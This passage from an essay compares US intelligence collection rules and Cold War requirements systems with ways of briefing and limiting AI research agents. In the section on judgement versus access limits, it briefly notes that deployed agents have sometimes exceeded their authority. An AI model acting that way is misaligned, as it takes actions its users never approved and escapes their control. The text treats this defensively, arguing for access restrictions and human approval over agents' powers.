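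The second is proportionality. The collection must be as tailored as feasible and must not affect privacy and civil liberties disproportionately. Depending on the circumstances, officials may weigh how important the objective is, how much the collection will probably contribute to it, how intrusive the collection is, how long it lasts, how it is likely to affect people (including bystanders), and how sensitive the data are.

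Suppose an agency suspects a foreign shipping firm of carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Investigating this is plainly on the list of permitted purposes. To show necessity, officials would first have to ask whether port records or a friendly embassy could settle the matter. If not, reading two export managers' email for three months would probably be proportionate, but intercepting all communications in the port city for a year probably would not be.

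Collecting a whole city's traffic would also count as bulk collection, the gathering of large quantities of data without selecting by name, number or other search term. Agencies may do this only after determining that targeted collection cannot reasonably get the information, and they may use the data for only six purposes, all protective. Understanding a foreign government's intentions is a legitimate objective for targeted collection but is not one of the six. Someone writing limits for an AI agent could likewise allow fewer purposes for less selective collection.

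Despite this detail, the order mostly does not restrict which techniques agencies use. A clause near the end of its main section preserves every signals intelligence technique that other laws and orders allow, as long as agencies follow the safeguards.

### The least intrusive feasible technique

The general rule on collection methods is in Executive Order 12333, the basic charter of the American intelligence agencies, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and President George W. Bush last revised in 2008. Section 2.4 requires the agencies to use the least intrusive collection techniques feasible inside the United States or against U.S. persons abroad. The rule does not protect foreigners in other countries, though Executive Order 14086 now gives them similar protection for signals intelligence.

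In practice, an officer ranks the techniques by intrusiveness and starts with the least intrusive. To find out whether an American engineer has met a foreign agent, she might look at public records, then interview a colleague, then have the engineer followed, and only then ask for a wiretap. "Feasible" means she need not try every step. She can skip the interview, for example, if it would tip the engineer off.

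The rule provides no way to rank two techniques that intrude in different ways, such as reading a month of phone records or questioning someone's mother. The order compensates by requiring approvals. Agencies may use electronic surveillance, physical searches without consent, mail surveillance, physical surveillance and monitoring devices only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. For techniques that would need a warrant in a criminal case, the Attorney General must also find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

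Section 2.12 forbids agencies to ask anyone else to do what the order prohibits. A company could adopt the same rule for AI agents, so that an employee who may not buy a leaked customer list may not send an agent to buy one either.

### How the FBI's powers widen with the evidence

The Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations, issued in 2008, set three levels of inquiry, each requiring a stronger factual basis than the one before.

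| Level | What agents need first | What they may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An authorised purpose, but no particular facts | Search public and government records, interview people, use informants, carry out surveillance that needs no court order |
| Preliminary investigation | Information or an allegation of a crime or a threat to national security | Use any lawful method except opening mail and the searches and wiretaps that need a judge's approval |
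| Full investigation | Specific facts that reasonably indicate a crime or threat | Use any lawful method, including those searches and wiretaps once a judge has agreed |

A preliminary investigation lasts six months. The head of the field office can extend it by up to six more, and any further extension requires approval from headquarters. An allegation therefore justifies only a limited period of looking for facts, and the inquiry should end if none turn up.

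The guidelines specify in advance what kind of evidence would justify more intrusion. This suits open-ended work well, because nobody can say on the first day how much intrusion the matter deserves. Civil liberties groups have objected mainly to the lowest level, at which the FBI may send an informant into someone's mosque or political group, a serious intrusion, without any factual reason to suspect that person.

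No source applies these levels to AI agents, but the manager could adapt them. She could let her agent read company registers and news reports from the start, but write openly to former employees only if it had found, say, an unexplained change of auditor. It would need her agreement to obtain court filings that cost money. She or someone else other than the agent would have to judge the evidence, because an agent that decides when to expand its own powers has no real limit on its methods.

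### What is in force in late 2026

Both executive orders still apply. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes Directive 126, which implements the complaints process under Executive Order 14086. The current EU-US data transfer agreement relies on that process and had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Directive 204 is also still on the list. The Federation of American Scientists' index gives January 2021 as the directive's latest date, although several other directives show amendments from 2025. Only parts of Presidential Policy Directive 28 remain in effect, because President Biden revoked most of it when he signed Executive Order 14086.

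Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continued. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, explains that the transition rules keep any existing authorisation in force until it expires, and that the court had approved a new set on 17 March, so the programme can run until March 2027. A court tested a similar rule in 2008, when Yahoo refused to obey an order issued under a lapsed predecessor of Section 702 and lost.

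Two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio just before the lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service, they wanted the agencies to look for other ways of watching the same targets, and the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. The expiry date made people reconsider the power, as intended, but it stopped nothing on the day itself. The lesson for anyone setting a deadline on an AI agent is to specify what happens to searches already under way.

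### Critics, replies and findings

Civil liberties groups have complained since 2022 that Executive Order 14086 permits too much, and the text partly supports them. The term "political instability" could apply to many countries. The President can add objectives, and can keep them secret if publishing them would endanger national security. Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose cases ended the two earlier data agreements, argued through his group NOYB that the United States had adopted the European word "proportionate" without accepting what European judges mean by it.

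The administration's implicit answer is that the list is only the first test, since each activity must also be necessary and proportionate. That is true, but the limits then depend on who applies these tests, and those people mostly work inside the government. The agencies decide whether an activity meets them. Complaints from abroad go to the civil liberties officer and then to a Data Protection Review Court, whose judges the Attorney General appoints. A complainant learns only that the review either found no violation or led to a remedy, not which of these happened or whether anyone was spying on them.

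Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the agreement. He challenged the review court's independence and the lack of prior authorisation for bulk collection. The General Court rejected his case in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), and his appeal was still pending in November 2026. At the conference Duball covered, Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission called the complaint "very wide" and said the Commission would keep defending the system. The order protects the review court's judges from dismissal except for causes such as misconduct or incapacity, but another president could rewrite it.

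The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has the clearest role of any outside body. The order encourages it to review both the agencies' procedures and the complaints process. In early 2025 President Trump dismissed its Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. Two of them sued, and a district judge ordered their reinstatement. Appeal judges suspended that ruling, and in July the full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension, according to MLex's *US appeals court denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings* (2025). The board's staff still published its *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards* (2025) that September, with a statement from one member, Beth Williams.

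In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will, as Law360 reported in *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The board members' case was still before the appeals court in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to protect the board. Klingvall thinks the Supreme Court's ruling chiefly affects the commercial side of the data agreement rather than government access to data. That may be legally correct, but the board is a weaker check on the agencies if its members can be fired for an unwelcome report.

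In March 2026, the surveillance court renewed the Section 702 programme for another year, despite reportedly criticising some of the agencies' search filters. The filters let analysts find Americans' messages in the intercepted material without getting approval, writing down a reason and keeping a record of the search, as the law requires. The public can't read the court's finding; this account comes from VPNLab's *Senators* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED.

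The government has committed in its documents to a declassification review of such rulings within 180 days, a period that ended in September. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported later that month that the deadline had passed without a release. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide misconduct. Two Democratic senators demanded an explanation by 6 November, and on 24 November EPIC, a privacy group, sued ODNI for the text. Until the ruling is released, nobody outside the government can tell whether the filters affected a handful of searches or many thousands.

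According to California Insider, the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2025 that the FBI had got better at following the rules for searching Section 702 data. The inspector general still considered oversight from inside and outside the bureau critical.

### Limits that need judgement and limits that withhold access

Most limits on purpose require interpretation, as do the standards of necessity, proportionality and "least intrusive feasible". An official decides what these terms mean in each case and records the reasons, but a lawyer or inspector may disagree months later. Limits on who may be targeted often require judgment too. For example, an analyst has to form a reasonable belief about whether the owner of an email address is a foreigner abroad.

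Other bounds work by keeping the collector from the information until something else has happened:

| Bound | What the collector must have first |
|---|---|
| Wiretap under Title I of FISA | A judge's order |
| FBI searches and wiretaps that need a warrant | A full investigation, then a judge's approval |
| Preliminary investigation lasting over a year | Approval from FBI headquarters |
| Personal data from signals intelligence | Training and a need to know |
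| Section 702 surveillance after March 2027 | New legislation and a new authorisation |

These cases still involve judgement, but someone other than the collector makes it beforehand. Without an order, a telephone company has no duty to connect the wiretap.

An AI agent can be limited by an instruction in its brief, such as "be proportionate", or by a restriction on its access, such as withholding the password to the personnel files. Agents in use have sometimes exceeded their authority, which is a reason to prefer access restrictions wherever they are suitable. But they can't keep an agent from looking into the founder's divorce while it reads the local newspaper. An approval rule also works only if the software refuses to proceed without approval. If the reports about the March ruling are right, American analysts had such a rule, but their search filters let them run searches without approval.

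## What intelligence officers said went wrong

Military manuals describe how requirements systems were meant to work. In the late 1950s several American officials described how they worked in practice, in articles for colleagues that the CIA kept classified until the 1990s. The broadest account is William Bundy's *The Guiding of Intelligence Collection* (1959), originally a talk to a conference of researchers. Bundy helped produce the CIA's national estimates, so he depended on what other people collected. Lowell Dunleigh, who received analysts' questions on behalf of the CIA's spies, presented the collectors' complaints in *Spy at Your Service, Sir* (1959). Stanley Smigel wrote *Some Views on the Theory and Practice of Intelligence Collection* as a middleman at the State Department, between analysts in Washington and diplomats abroad. Heffter wrote last and cited both Bundy and Dunleigh,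 so his account is not fully independent of theirs.

Apart from one old budget survey, nobody seems to have counted how many requirements went wrong. The articles cover one government over a few years, mostly its spying on the Soviet bloc, and censors have blacked out parts of the text. The writers also had to stay on good terms with colleagues. Bundy spent two years chairing a group that told the National Security Council how well intelligence was performing, and he found its reports evasive because people would not "confess their sins in front of others". He was also speaking in front of others, so the same pressure may have shaped his account. Still, these men held different positions in the system, so a fault that several of them describe was probably real, even if nobody can say how common it was.

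### Bletchley and Washington

Bundy had seen guidance work well once, during the Second World War, at the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley. Three teams worked side by side in the wings of one low brick building. One produced finished intelligence, another did intermediate processing, and the third controlled collection. Their members knew each other by first name and had been in their jobs long enough to understand each other's problems. The weekly meeting that controlled collection took about an hour, including discussion of new ideas.

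He thought two conditions made this possible, and he did not expect to see them together again in a large organisation. The subject was narrow and almost entirely military, so people seldom argued about what mattered. There was also only one collection system, and anyone unsure of its capabilities could check fairly quickly.

By 1959 he counted ten main customers in Washington and even more collectors. Any office that produced intelligence could send a question to any or all of the collectors. The CIA's Office of Central Reference numbered and forwarded most of these questions but did not police them.

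The situation of a manager with one research agent is closer to Bletchley's than to Washington's, because she has a single collector and can test what it can do. Her subject may be much less clear-cut than a war, though. Bundy also said that the ideal unit was one person who did all the collecting and analysis. A research agent resembles that person, because the same program writes the queries and reads the results. This may prevent some of the misunderstandings that these officials describe between analysts and collectors, but misunderstandings can still arise between the agent and the manager who briefed it.

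### Questions that arrived cold

Bundy said he had been told that more than half of the requirements passed between agencies arrived "cold", meaning that nobody had warned the collectors or discussed what they could be expected to do. Such a requirement might name several possible collectors, each of whom might conscientiously try to fill it, though Bundy thought it would almost be better if they didn't. He thought choosing the right collector was probably the weakest link in the whole process. He blamed distance, secrecy, staff turnover and, in small part, the academic habit of working alone.

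Some questions could have been answered without a collector. Bundy mentions "ghastly fiascos" in which spies went to great effort for results that careful reading of the open literature would have produced. Dunleigh describes a request about a transport facility in a country that was hard to enter. Headquarters had already cabled the station abroad when an officer who vaguely remembered the subject found the answer in the files. Smigel writes that at the State Department, embassies replied sharply when asked for information they had already reported, and that the bad feeling could hurt every other customer who relied on them. All three describe requests that should have failed the Army's validation check for an existing answer.

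The only count comes from a Bureau of the Budget survey of about 1950, which Smigel cites. It found that his department's intelligence bureau rejected or heavily altered one request in six. Some of those requests were presumably sound and only needed adapting to a short-staffed embassy. The figure also excludes any poor requests the bureau missed.

Other questions reached the right person in a useless form. Bundy's example is a requirement that asks only for the production capacity of a Soviet plant. The only available source might be a layman who once visited the plant. He couldn't estimate its output, but he might remember the floor space, the height of the chimneys and the size of the loading bays, so the analyst should ask about those and work out the capacity himself. Dunleigh had a similar complaint about analysts who asked whether the government of Country X would last until the next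 election. He wanted them to say what evidence would show that it was crumbling, so that collectors could look for it. An early sign of Communist control of the press, for instance, might be an attempt to control the supply of newsprint.

This advice needs some adjusting for a research agent, which does the analyst's work as well as the collector's. A user can reasonably ask the agent whether the government of Country X will last and let it choose which signs to look for. But unless the agent reports which signs it chose, the user can't tell whether it looked at the newsprint or only at opinion polls.

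Useful questions can be sent too early. Smigel imagines an embassy in "Lower Routinia" that cables rumours of a coup led by an air marshal. Within hours, an analyst in Washington wants to send back five questions, including who supports the marshal and where the army and navy stand. Smigel would hold them because the embassy is obviously already working on the story, and a list from Washington might push it towards the wrong details or insult its staff. He would send the questions if nothing more arrived after a reasonable time, or if the cable showed that the embassy had misread the situation or lacked information that Washington had.

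Collectors complained bitterly to Bundy that customers seldom told them whether their reports were useful. The State Department and the armed services appraised their own posts abroad quite rigorously, but the CIA's collectors mostly served other offices, whose staff were reluctant to criticise a service they did not command. Dunleigh suggested that if analysts had to pay for secret reports at cost, they would order less and complain more about quality, which he would have welcomed. Users of AI agents do spend money or time on each run, but a user who discards a bad report without saying what was wrong with it gives no more feedback than the analysts did.

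### Which kind of requirement suits whom

Heffter traced much of the friction to people who wanted different things from the same piece of paper. His three kinds of requirement each suit a different party:

| Kind | Whom it suits | Example from the 1950s | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of needs | The analyst, who can publish every gap at once | The Periodic Requirements Lists, which the CIA revised three times a year | Does not settle which need comes first |
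| Directive | The administrator, who wants one ranked system | An order from a collection service's headquarters to its people abroad | Hard to use when a collector has many customers and uncertain abilities |
| Request | The collector, who can turn it down | A question to a particular service, from twenty words to fifty pages long | Nobody ranks it against other customers' requests |

Some heads of stations and branches refused to handle the periodic lists because they were "not really requirements". Others used them anyway. The lists were up to date and dealt mainly with current politics, on which nearly every collector sometimes picked up information without extra effort.

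Heffter thought directives worked best where the sender had authority over the collector, one customer mattered far more than the rest, and a single collection method had precise, known limits. Technical collection often came close to meeting these conditions. When a system clearly could deliver one thing or another but not both, someone had to choose and was able to. Spying met none of the conditions, because spy services worked for every agency, took orders from none of these customers, and could not say exactly what they were able to find out.

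By these tests, a user should be able to give an AI agent directives, since she is in charge and is its only customer. But the condition about known limits may not hold. If she does not know which records the agent can open, she may order something it cannot deliver and receive a substitute.

### Requirements that the collector asks for

A solicited requirement begins when a collector finds that he has, or will soon have, a source who knows about a subject on some general list. He tells the customer who cares about that subject, and the customer writes questions to fit the source. American services regularly used this method for defectors and for people about to travel legally behind the Iron Curtain. Suppose a chemist was going to a conference in Moscow. The customer could ask about the two laboratories she would visit and leave out the other fifty. Heffter thought this method produced requirements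 "of great precision and immediate practical value". In a jointly developed requirement, the collector and customer write the questions together, usually on a broad subject.

Dunleigh had a small success of this kind. During a crisis abroad he phoned an overworked analyst and asked him to take five minutes to think of some questions. The analyst already knew roughly what the sources could do, and he came up with three. One was out of date within hours, but the spies answered the other two the next day.

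Bundy wondered whether, for all day-to-day spying requirements, the service should describe in general terms what a source could do and then ask customers what they wanted from it. This was feasible in East Germany, where there were plenty of sources. In the Soviet Union there were so few that even a vague description might identify one, so a middleman had to coax suitable questions out of customers without telling them why.

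An AI agent seldom has a secret source to protect, so before starting it could tell the manager that it can search the company register and the court index but not the credit agency's files, and ask what she wants from each. But both of them may then think only about what the agent can search. Bundy had noticed the same habit in historians, who pick subjects with ample material, and in intelligence analysts. He thought that the more material an analyst already had, the harder it was to get him to look for gaps.

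### How small questions inherit a high rank

Heffter accepted that requests would be enough if collectors could satisfy everyone, but they couldn't. Somebody had to decide whose questions came first, and he considered this the main unsolved problem.

The top-level ranking, the Priority National Intelligence Objectives, did roughly the job that the National Intelligence Priorities Framework does today. According to Bundy, it began in September 1950 as a short statement of about eight categories. By 1959 it had about fifty items in three ranks, which senior officials reviewed every year. Below it, a committee of the main agencies drew up lists of targets for the CIA's spies. Its 1952 list for the Soviet Union had 18 targets, and its 1956 list had 379. Heffter does not say which countries the 1956 list covered, so part of the increase may reflect wider coverage. The committee later issued shorter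 selections from the 1956 list.

The committee gave each target the same rank as the national objective it related to. Every objective concerning the Soviet bloc was ranked first or second, so a list of 300 targets might have 100 marked first and 200 marked second. A station chief who can manage only four targets would get little help from such a list in choosing them.

Heffter's main objection was to the inheritance itself. A question that touches a first-rank objective may contribute almost nothing to it, while another may go a long way towards meeting a second-rank one. He used no numbers, but the point is easy to put as a product. If w is the weight of an objective and c is the share of it that an answer would supply, the answer is worth

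v = w × c.

In a hypothetical example, one item adds 1% to an objective with weight 10, and another adds 40% to an objective with weight 5. The first scores 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the second scores 5 × 0.40 = 2, which is twenty times as much. The committee ranked items only by the objective's weight, w, so it put the first item on top.

The chance of success also matters. If the first item is certain to succeed and the second has only a one-in-ten chance, their expected scores are 0.1 and 0.2, so the second still ranks higher. Neither score accounts for cost or for whether getting the information requires spying. Heffter mentions a friendly country whose economic stability was a second-rank objective but might not call for secret collection. The committee knew about these problems and had tried to correct for them, for instance by leaving out targets that other methods could cover.

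Customers could exploit the rank their requests inherited from national objectives. The standard form let an analyst mark his need as "standard", "great" or "urgent". His own office would probably catch a gross exaggeration, but nobody compared his "urgent" with another agency's. If the collector was unimpressed, the analyst could almost always point to a national objective connected to his request. Heffter compared this to citing the U.S. Constitution in a suburban zoning dispute. If the manager tells a research agent that sanctions matter most, it might make a similar mistake and spend an hour on every page that mentions them, however little information the page has about her supplier.

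The officials disagreed about how useful the target lists were. Bundy called them a fairly reliable standard for judging incoming questions, and Dunleigh said collectors were using them more and more. Heffter found that customers rarely cited them, even though the lists were over a hundred times longer than the national objectives and the same analysts had supplied the entries. He wondered if the analysts regarded the lists as a paper exercise. Both accounts could be true if collectors used the lists for planning while customers mostly ignored them.

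Some people wanted one central office to rank every requirement. Heffter thought the office would need experts whom nobody could spare, would fall behind events, and would tend to "ratify the obvious and sidestep the prickly". He preferred a trial limited to the CIA's spies. Orders would reach them through a single channel, and anyone whose request was challenged would have to show that it related to one of those orders. This seems to allow the old problem to recur, since he had just explained how easily people can claim such a relation.

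### Whether narrow questions come from broad ones

Officials spoke of "deriving" specific requirements from general ones, or of "breaking them down". Heffter suspected that this was a "convenient but misleading fiction", and that people might be thinking up the specific questions independently and then finding an objective to put them under. He pointed out that nobody could believe a fifty-word objective contained the hundreds of thousands of questions that officers would ask in pursuing it. Many of those questions were not inevitable, and different ones might have served better.

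He raised this as a possibility and offered little evidence beyond the mismatch in size. The explanation is more convincing for some requirements than for others. The Army engineer who asked about type C obstacles did derive his question, because he started from a known list of four types and a decision that depended on only one of them. An analyst given a national objective about the stability of a continent has nothing so definite to start from.

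Many AI research agents begin by breaking a goal into smaller questions. Heffter was writing about committees, but his doubt applies here too. If an agent turns "look into this company" into twelve questions, those questions weren't in the instruction, and most of them probably came from training material about company checks. They may be excellent questions, but listing them under the goal shows only that each is related to it. The twelve answers together might not settle the matter, and the manager's real worry could be a question that isn't on the list.

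The engineer's test, whether an answer would change what she does, would remove idle questions. To find missing questions, she could ask someone who has not seen the list to write a second one. If the two lists differ a lot, the goal probably left most of the choice of questions to whoever wrote the list.

### Customers who send nothing

Most of the customers in these articles were analysts, who did make requests. Arthur Hulnick, a former CIA officer, argued in *What's Wrong with the Intelligence Cycle?* (2006) that policymakers seldom supply requirements. They expect the intelligence services to know what they need and to warn them when something comes up. Neveen Abdalla and Philip Davies cite him in *Intelligence, Policy, and the Mandate* (2021) and add that middle managers then have to guess the requirements. When policymakers do make a request, it is often too vague, too detailed or impossible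 to meet.

The problem dates back to at least 1948, when Sherman Kent, an early theorist of intelligence analysis, wrote to the CIA's director that its analysts needed closer contact with the people they served. His letter, which *Synthesizing with Clients* quotes, proposed that an analyst join the National Security Council's staff discussions, so that the analysts would learn exactly what their customers required and the customers would learn what the analysts could do.

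Nearly thirty years later, a CIA study team interviewed officials on both sides. In its draft, *Letter to Mr. Kent* (1976), the team complained of poor feedback and of policymakers who kept their plans secret. It called these problems "perennial" and probably endless. Policymakers were fairly keen on intelligence, but daily business kept distracting them, so the team concluded that most of the initiative had to come from the intelligence side. *Intelligence Community Policymaker Integration*, a later CIA collection of essays, calls this conclusion a truism.

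Intelligence officers have an interest in blaming customers who don't state their needs. The policymakers in the 1976 study had little confidence in most of the forecasts they received, so some may have kept quiet because they did not expect a useful answer. The team also found that much policy came from desk officers and the people who drafted papers for their superiors, so an intelligence service waiting for a senior policymaker to state his needs could be waiting for the wrong person.

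The manager does give the agent an instruction, but "look into this company" is close to what Hulnick described, because she is relying on the agent to know what should worry her.

### Why people cannot say what they need

Librarians had been dealing with a similar difficulty, and they had less reason to blame the customer. Robert Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), pointed out that a person with a question has to describe something he does not know. Taylor divided the process into four levels. The examples here are invented:

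- **Visceral need:** a vague dissatisfaction, which the person probably can't put into words. The manager feels uneasy after a meeting with the supplier.
- **Conscious need:** a rambling description in her own head. Something about their money seems odd.
- **Formalised need:** a clear statement of the question. Can this firm survive for the two years of the contract?
- **Compromised need:** the question as she puts it to the system, which she has recast to suit what she thinks the system holds. Please find the last three years' accounts.

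People usually arrive at the desk with the compromised version of their need, often asking for a particular book or report. A good librarian works back to the formalised need, and if possible to the conscious one, before searching. In one interview, a librarian remembered an engineer who wanted material on "contact terminals". The librarian suggested spring terminals, then soldered ones, and after a few exchanges learned that the engineer meant the wrapped kind. Knowing some radio engineering helped the librarian.

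According to Taylor, librarians try to find out five things: the subject, why the person is asking, what the person is like, how the question fits the way the library files its material, and what sort of answer the person would accept. He saw an inquiry as negotiable and likely to change during the search, not as a command. His evidence was taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with librarians in specialist libraries, whose users were unusually motivated. He admitted that nobody had figures on the process.

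Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) extended this idea in *ASK for Information Retrieval*. ASK stands for "anomalous state of knowledge". Someone facing a problem realizes that she doesn't know enough, but usually can't specify what she needs to know. Search systems of the time looked for the document that best matched her request. They treated the request as a description of the ideal document, even though a request comes from what the user doesn't know and a document records what its author does know.

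The researchers proposed that users describe their problem without specifying the missing information. A program would turn the description into a network of associated words, choose a search strategy to suit it, and repeat the process as the user's understanding changed. In their design study, the researchers judged ordinary matching to be intuitively suitable for only 2 of 35 people. They were judging the shape of people's problems, and had not yet shown that a finished system would serve the other 33 better.

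This is compatible with the intelligence officers' wish for questions to be as specific as possible. Bundy and Dunleigh both asked for background along with the questions, so that the collector would understand their purpose. The Army also starts from the commander's decision, which he knows, and works towards the facts he lacks. A user of an AI agent could likewise explain that her last supplier went bankrupt and she lost a season's sales, then correct the narrow questions the agent suggests. Language models can read a page of explanation, which the search systems of 1982 were not built to use.

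### In defence of formal requirements

Bundy found in the old files on the national objectives that "many powerful voices" had predicted they would be a waste of time. He disagreed because agencies fought hard over the wording every year, and people do not usually fight over something that has no effect. They may also fight over status. He admitted that the objectives could not predict where the next crisis would break out, and that they needed many stages of translation before they could guide a collector. Smigel defended the long-standing instructions that most colleagues sneered at, because they covered routine subjects that nobody would think to ask about in a hurry, and revising them gave people a chance to introduce new ideas.

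The fullest modern defence of the requirements system is by Abdalla and Davies, who quote a CIA official's remark that the system "has few friends". They call it a necessary evil and attribute many of its failures to policymakers who do not take part. They argue that a formal list of priorities not only guides collectors but also determines budgets, gives agencies a reason to cooperate and supports permission for risky operations. They credit the process with helping the Clinton administration to evacuate Americans quickly at the start of the Rwandan genocide, when a low priority suddenly became a high one. They do not show that a less formal system would have been slower. Blaming busy policymakers also does not justify a procedure that depends on their constant attention, if all policymakers are busy.

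Their argument about accountability is stronger. Intelligence managers who decide for themselves what is important come close to making policy, which is not their job. A written requirement also lets an auditor later compare what an agency did and spent with what somebody asked for. An informal phone call like Dunleigh's may get a better answer by the next day, but it leaves an auditor much less to check. Similarly, if the manager's agent researches the founder's divorce, her firm can check her brief to see whether she asked it to.

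## What reviews of requirements systems found

A written requirement makes it possible to check later whether it influenced the work, but somebody has to do the checking. In the mid-1970s, officials and then a Senate committee examined whether American intelligence agencies were working on a short list of questions from the Director of Central Intelligence. More recently, Army trainers have reported on how staffs handle their priority intelligence requirements (PIRs) in exercises.

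### Colby's short list

When William Colby became Director of Central Intelligence in 1973, he ran the CIA and was responsible for coordinating the other agencies. But he could not compel the Defense Department, which received about 80% of the national intelligence budget, to follow his guidance. The director already issued an annual table that assigned a priority from 1 to 7 to each of 83 topics in each of 120 countries. The table had 9,960 entries, too many for anyone to use it to decide what to do first.

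Colby (1974), in *Key Intelligence Questions for FY 1974*, blamed two old obstacles: the people who decided what to study were separate from the people who allocated money, and nobody had a system for evaluating performance. His Key Intelligence Questions, a short list he would issue each year, were meant to fix both. For each question, a National Intelligence Officer, a senior specialist in a region or subject, would work out a strategy with the agencies, which would promise to collect particular information or write particular reports. At the end of the year, Colby would evaluate each agency's contribution and use the results in his budget advice to the President.

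The CIA's *Key Intelligence Questions for Fiscal Year 1975* (1974) contains nearly all of that year's 69 questions, with some passages blacked out. Question 7 is about "the accuracies of the Soviet SS-X-16, 17, 18 and 19" missiles. Question 30 is "What are the prospects for Yugoslavia following the departure of Tito?" Analysts could at least recognise an answer to Question 7, but they had no way to settle Question 30 within the year because Tito was still in power. A few questions had an obvious use. The answer to Question 25, for example, had to describe the Warsaw Pact's forces in central Europe in enough detail to support talks on troop cuts. But none of the released questions has a deadline, and according to the introduction, their order implies no ranking because all are of major importance.

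Colby had wanted a tighter list. The CIA's *KIQ-KEP Program for FY 1975* (1974) set a target of no more than fifty questions, each on a single subject. (KIQs are the key intelligence questions, and the KEP is the process for evaluating them.) The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Key Intelligence Questions for FY 1975* (1974) supported the programme and repeated the department's request for "a short list of specific, factual questions". But each agency and customer had topics to add, and Colby had received so many proposals for the first list that accepting them all would have changed its character.

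The CIA's *Key Intelligence Questions for FY 1974* (1974), a file of Colby's letters to the agencies, shows how he chose the questions. Each had to identify a problem of major current importance to policymakers and provide a basis for measuring performance. He also tried to include subjects on which the agencies were already spending a lot or probably soon would. This makes sense for a budget tool, but it makes the later findings harder to interpret, because an agency might have been working on the questions only because Colby had picked ones that matched its work.

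Colby wrote to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the introduction now called the questions "guidance" and no longer mentioned "tasking". In Heffter's terms, he had made the list less of a directive and more of an inventory.

### The evaluation on paper

The CIA's *Key Intelligence Questions Evaluation Process* (1974) describes a plan to compare two reports on each question. A baseline report would record what the agencies knew at the start, what they wanted to know and how they expected to find out. A performance report would record what they had learned, what they still did not know, how much effort they had spent and whether the customers were satisfied. A question with a satisfactory answer would come off the list, and a partly answered one could return in a new form. The agencies would try this on 12 questions between March and September 1974.

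On the following year's more demanding form, in the CIA's *Key Intelligence Questions Evaluation Program*, the National Intelligence Officers had to rate each question on a seven-step scale from "completely satisfied" to "totally unsatisfied" and estimate what share of the new information each collection method had supplied. The agencies' managers estimated the costs. If intercepted signals had supplied half of the new information on a question for a tenth of the money, a budget officer would have a reason to spend more on interception.

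The baseline report would be easy to adapt for an AI agent. If the manager writes down what she knows about her supplier before the run, she can see afterwards how much of a ten-page report is new to her.

### Questions that came after the work had started

Colby circulated the first list on 9 January 1974, halfway through the fiscal year it covered, which then ran from July to June. In March he called the first evaluation a "shakedown cruise". He had hoped that a committee of senior customers, under Henry Kissinger, would meet to approve the questions, but Kissinger's schedule did not allow a meeting, so Colby had to ask each member for comments in writing. Even so, Kissinger's staff had proposed changes, and the Treasury had collected suggestions from other departments, including Commerce and Agriculture.

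The second list came out on 9 August 1974, more than five weeks into the year it covered. Colby had expected the trial evaluation to help him improve the wording, but the trial would not end for another three weeks and its report was not due until October. The third list was still a draft on 27 August 1975, eight weeks into its year, according to the CIA's *Key Intelligence Questions for FY 1976* (1975).

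One of the questions proposed for that third year, in the CIA's *Proposed China Key Intelligence Question* (1975), repeats the previous year's question 6 almost word for word and then adds a more specific question. The repeated part covers Soviet objectives, plans and perceptions concerning strategic weapons, and is too broad for anyone to answer completely enough to take it off the list.

The strategy reports came even later than the questions. Carver (1975), in *Revised Key Intelligence Questions Strategy Reports*, sent out the last 13 for fiscal year 1975 on 24 March, seven and a half months after the questions. The U.S. Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, put the gap at nine months. By either count, most of the fiscal year had passed, and the committee found that the reports mainly listed work already under way.

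### What the product reviewers found

Colby's staff also included a 13-person Product Review Division, which checked analysts' published reports. Its deputy chief wrote in May 1974 that its reviewers were "about as welcome in some quarters as tax collectors". James Marchio, in *Review of National Intelligence* (2018), recounts the division's history using declassified files.

In October and November 1974 the reviewers read the main publications of current intelligence, short articles on recent events. On a standard sheet they recorded, among other things, which key questions each article addressed. The officer who covered Latin America, Cyprus, Greece and Turkey concluded that current intelligence "has not focused on the KIQs". He also thought the agencies published too much for the sake of publishing, and analysts often failed to explain what their facts meant.

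A summary at the end of November rated more than half of 99 articles as "marginal" or "filler". Marchio, in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), gives their sources:

| Publication | Articles |
|---|---|
| National Intelligence Daily, from the CIA | 35 |
| Defense Intelligence Notices, from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | 35 |
| National Intelligence Bulletin, a joint publication | 25 |
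| Memorandums for the White House Situation Room | 4 |

Marchio does not say which region the 99 articles covered. It was probably East Asia, because the bad examples he reproduces from that month are all about China and Korea, and he contrasts the result with better findings for "other areas", such as the Soviet Union. If so, the figure describes one region in one month.

The rating also did not measure whether the questions had guided the work, because an article could deal with a key question and still be rated poor. One of the bad examples reported that North Korea might be digging more tunnels under the border, based on the word of a low-level defector who may not have known. The reviewer objected to the source, but the subject fitted question 43, about developments that might upset the balance between the two Koreas.

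Daily publications were perhaps the wrong place to look for answers, since the day's news seldom covers questions such as a missile's accuracy. In the CIA's *FY 1975 KIQ Strategy Report* on Soviet internal politics, the responsible officer worried that demands for current intelligence and other research were leaving too little effort for work on such questions. If he was right, the daily reports that customers requested were taking effort away from the longer studies they had also requested.

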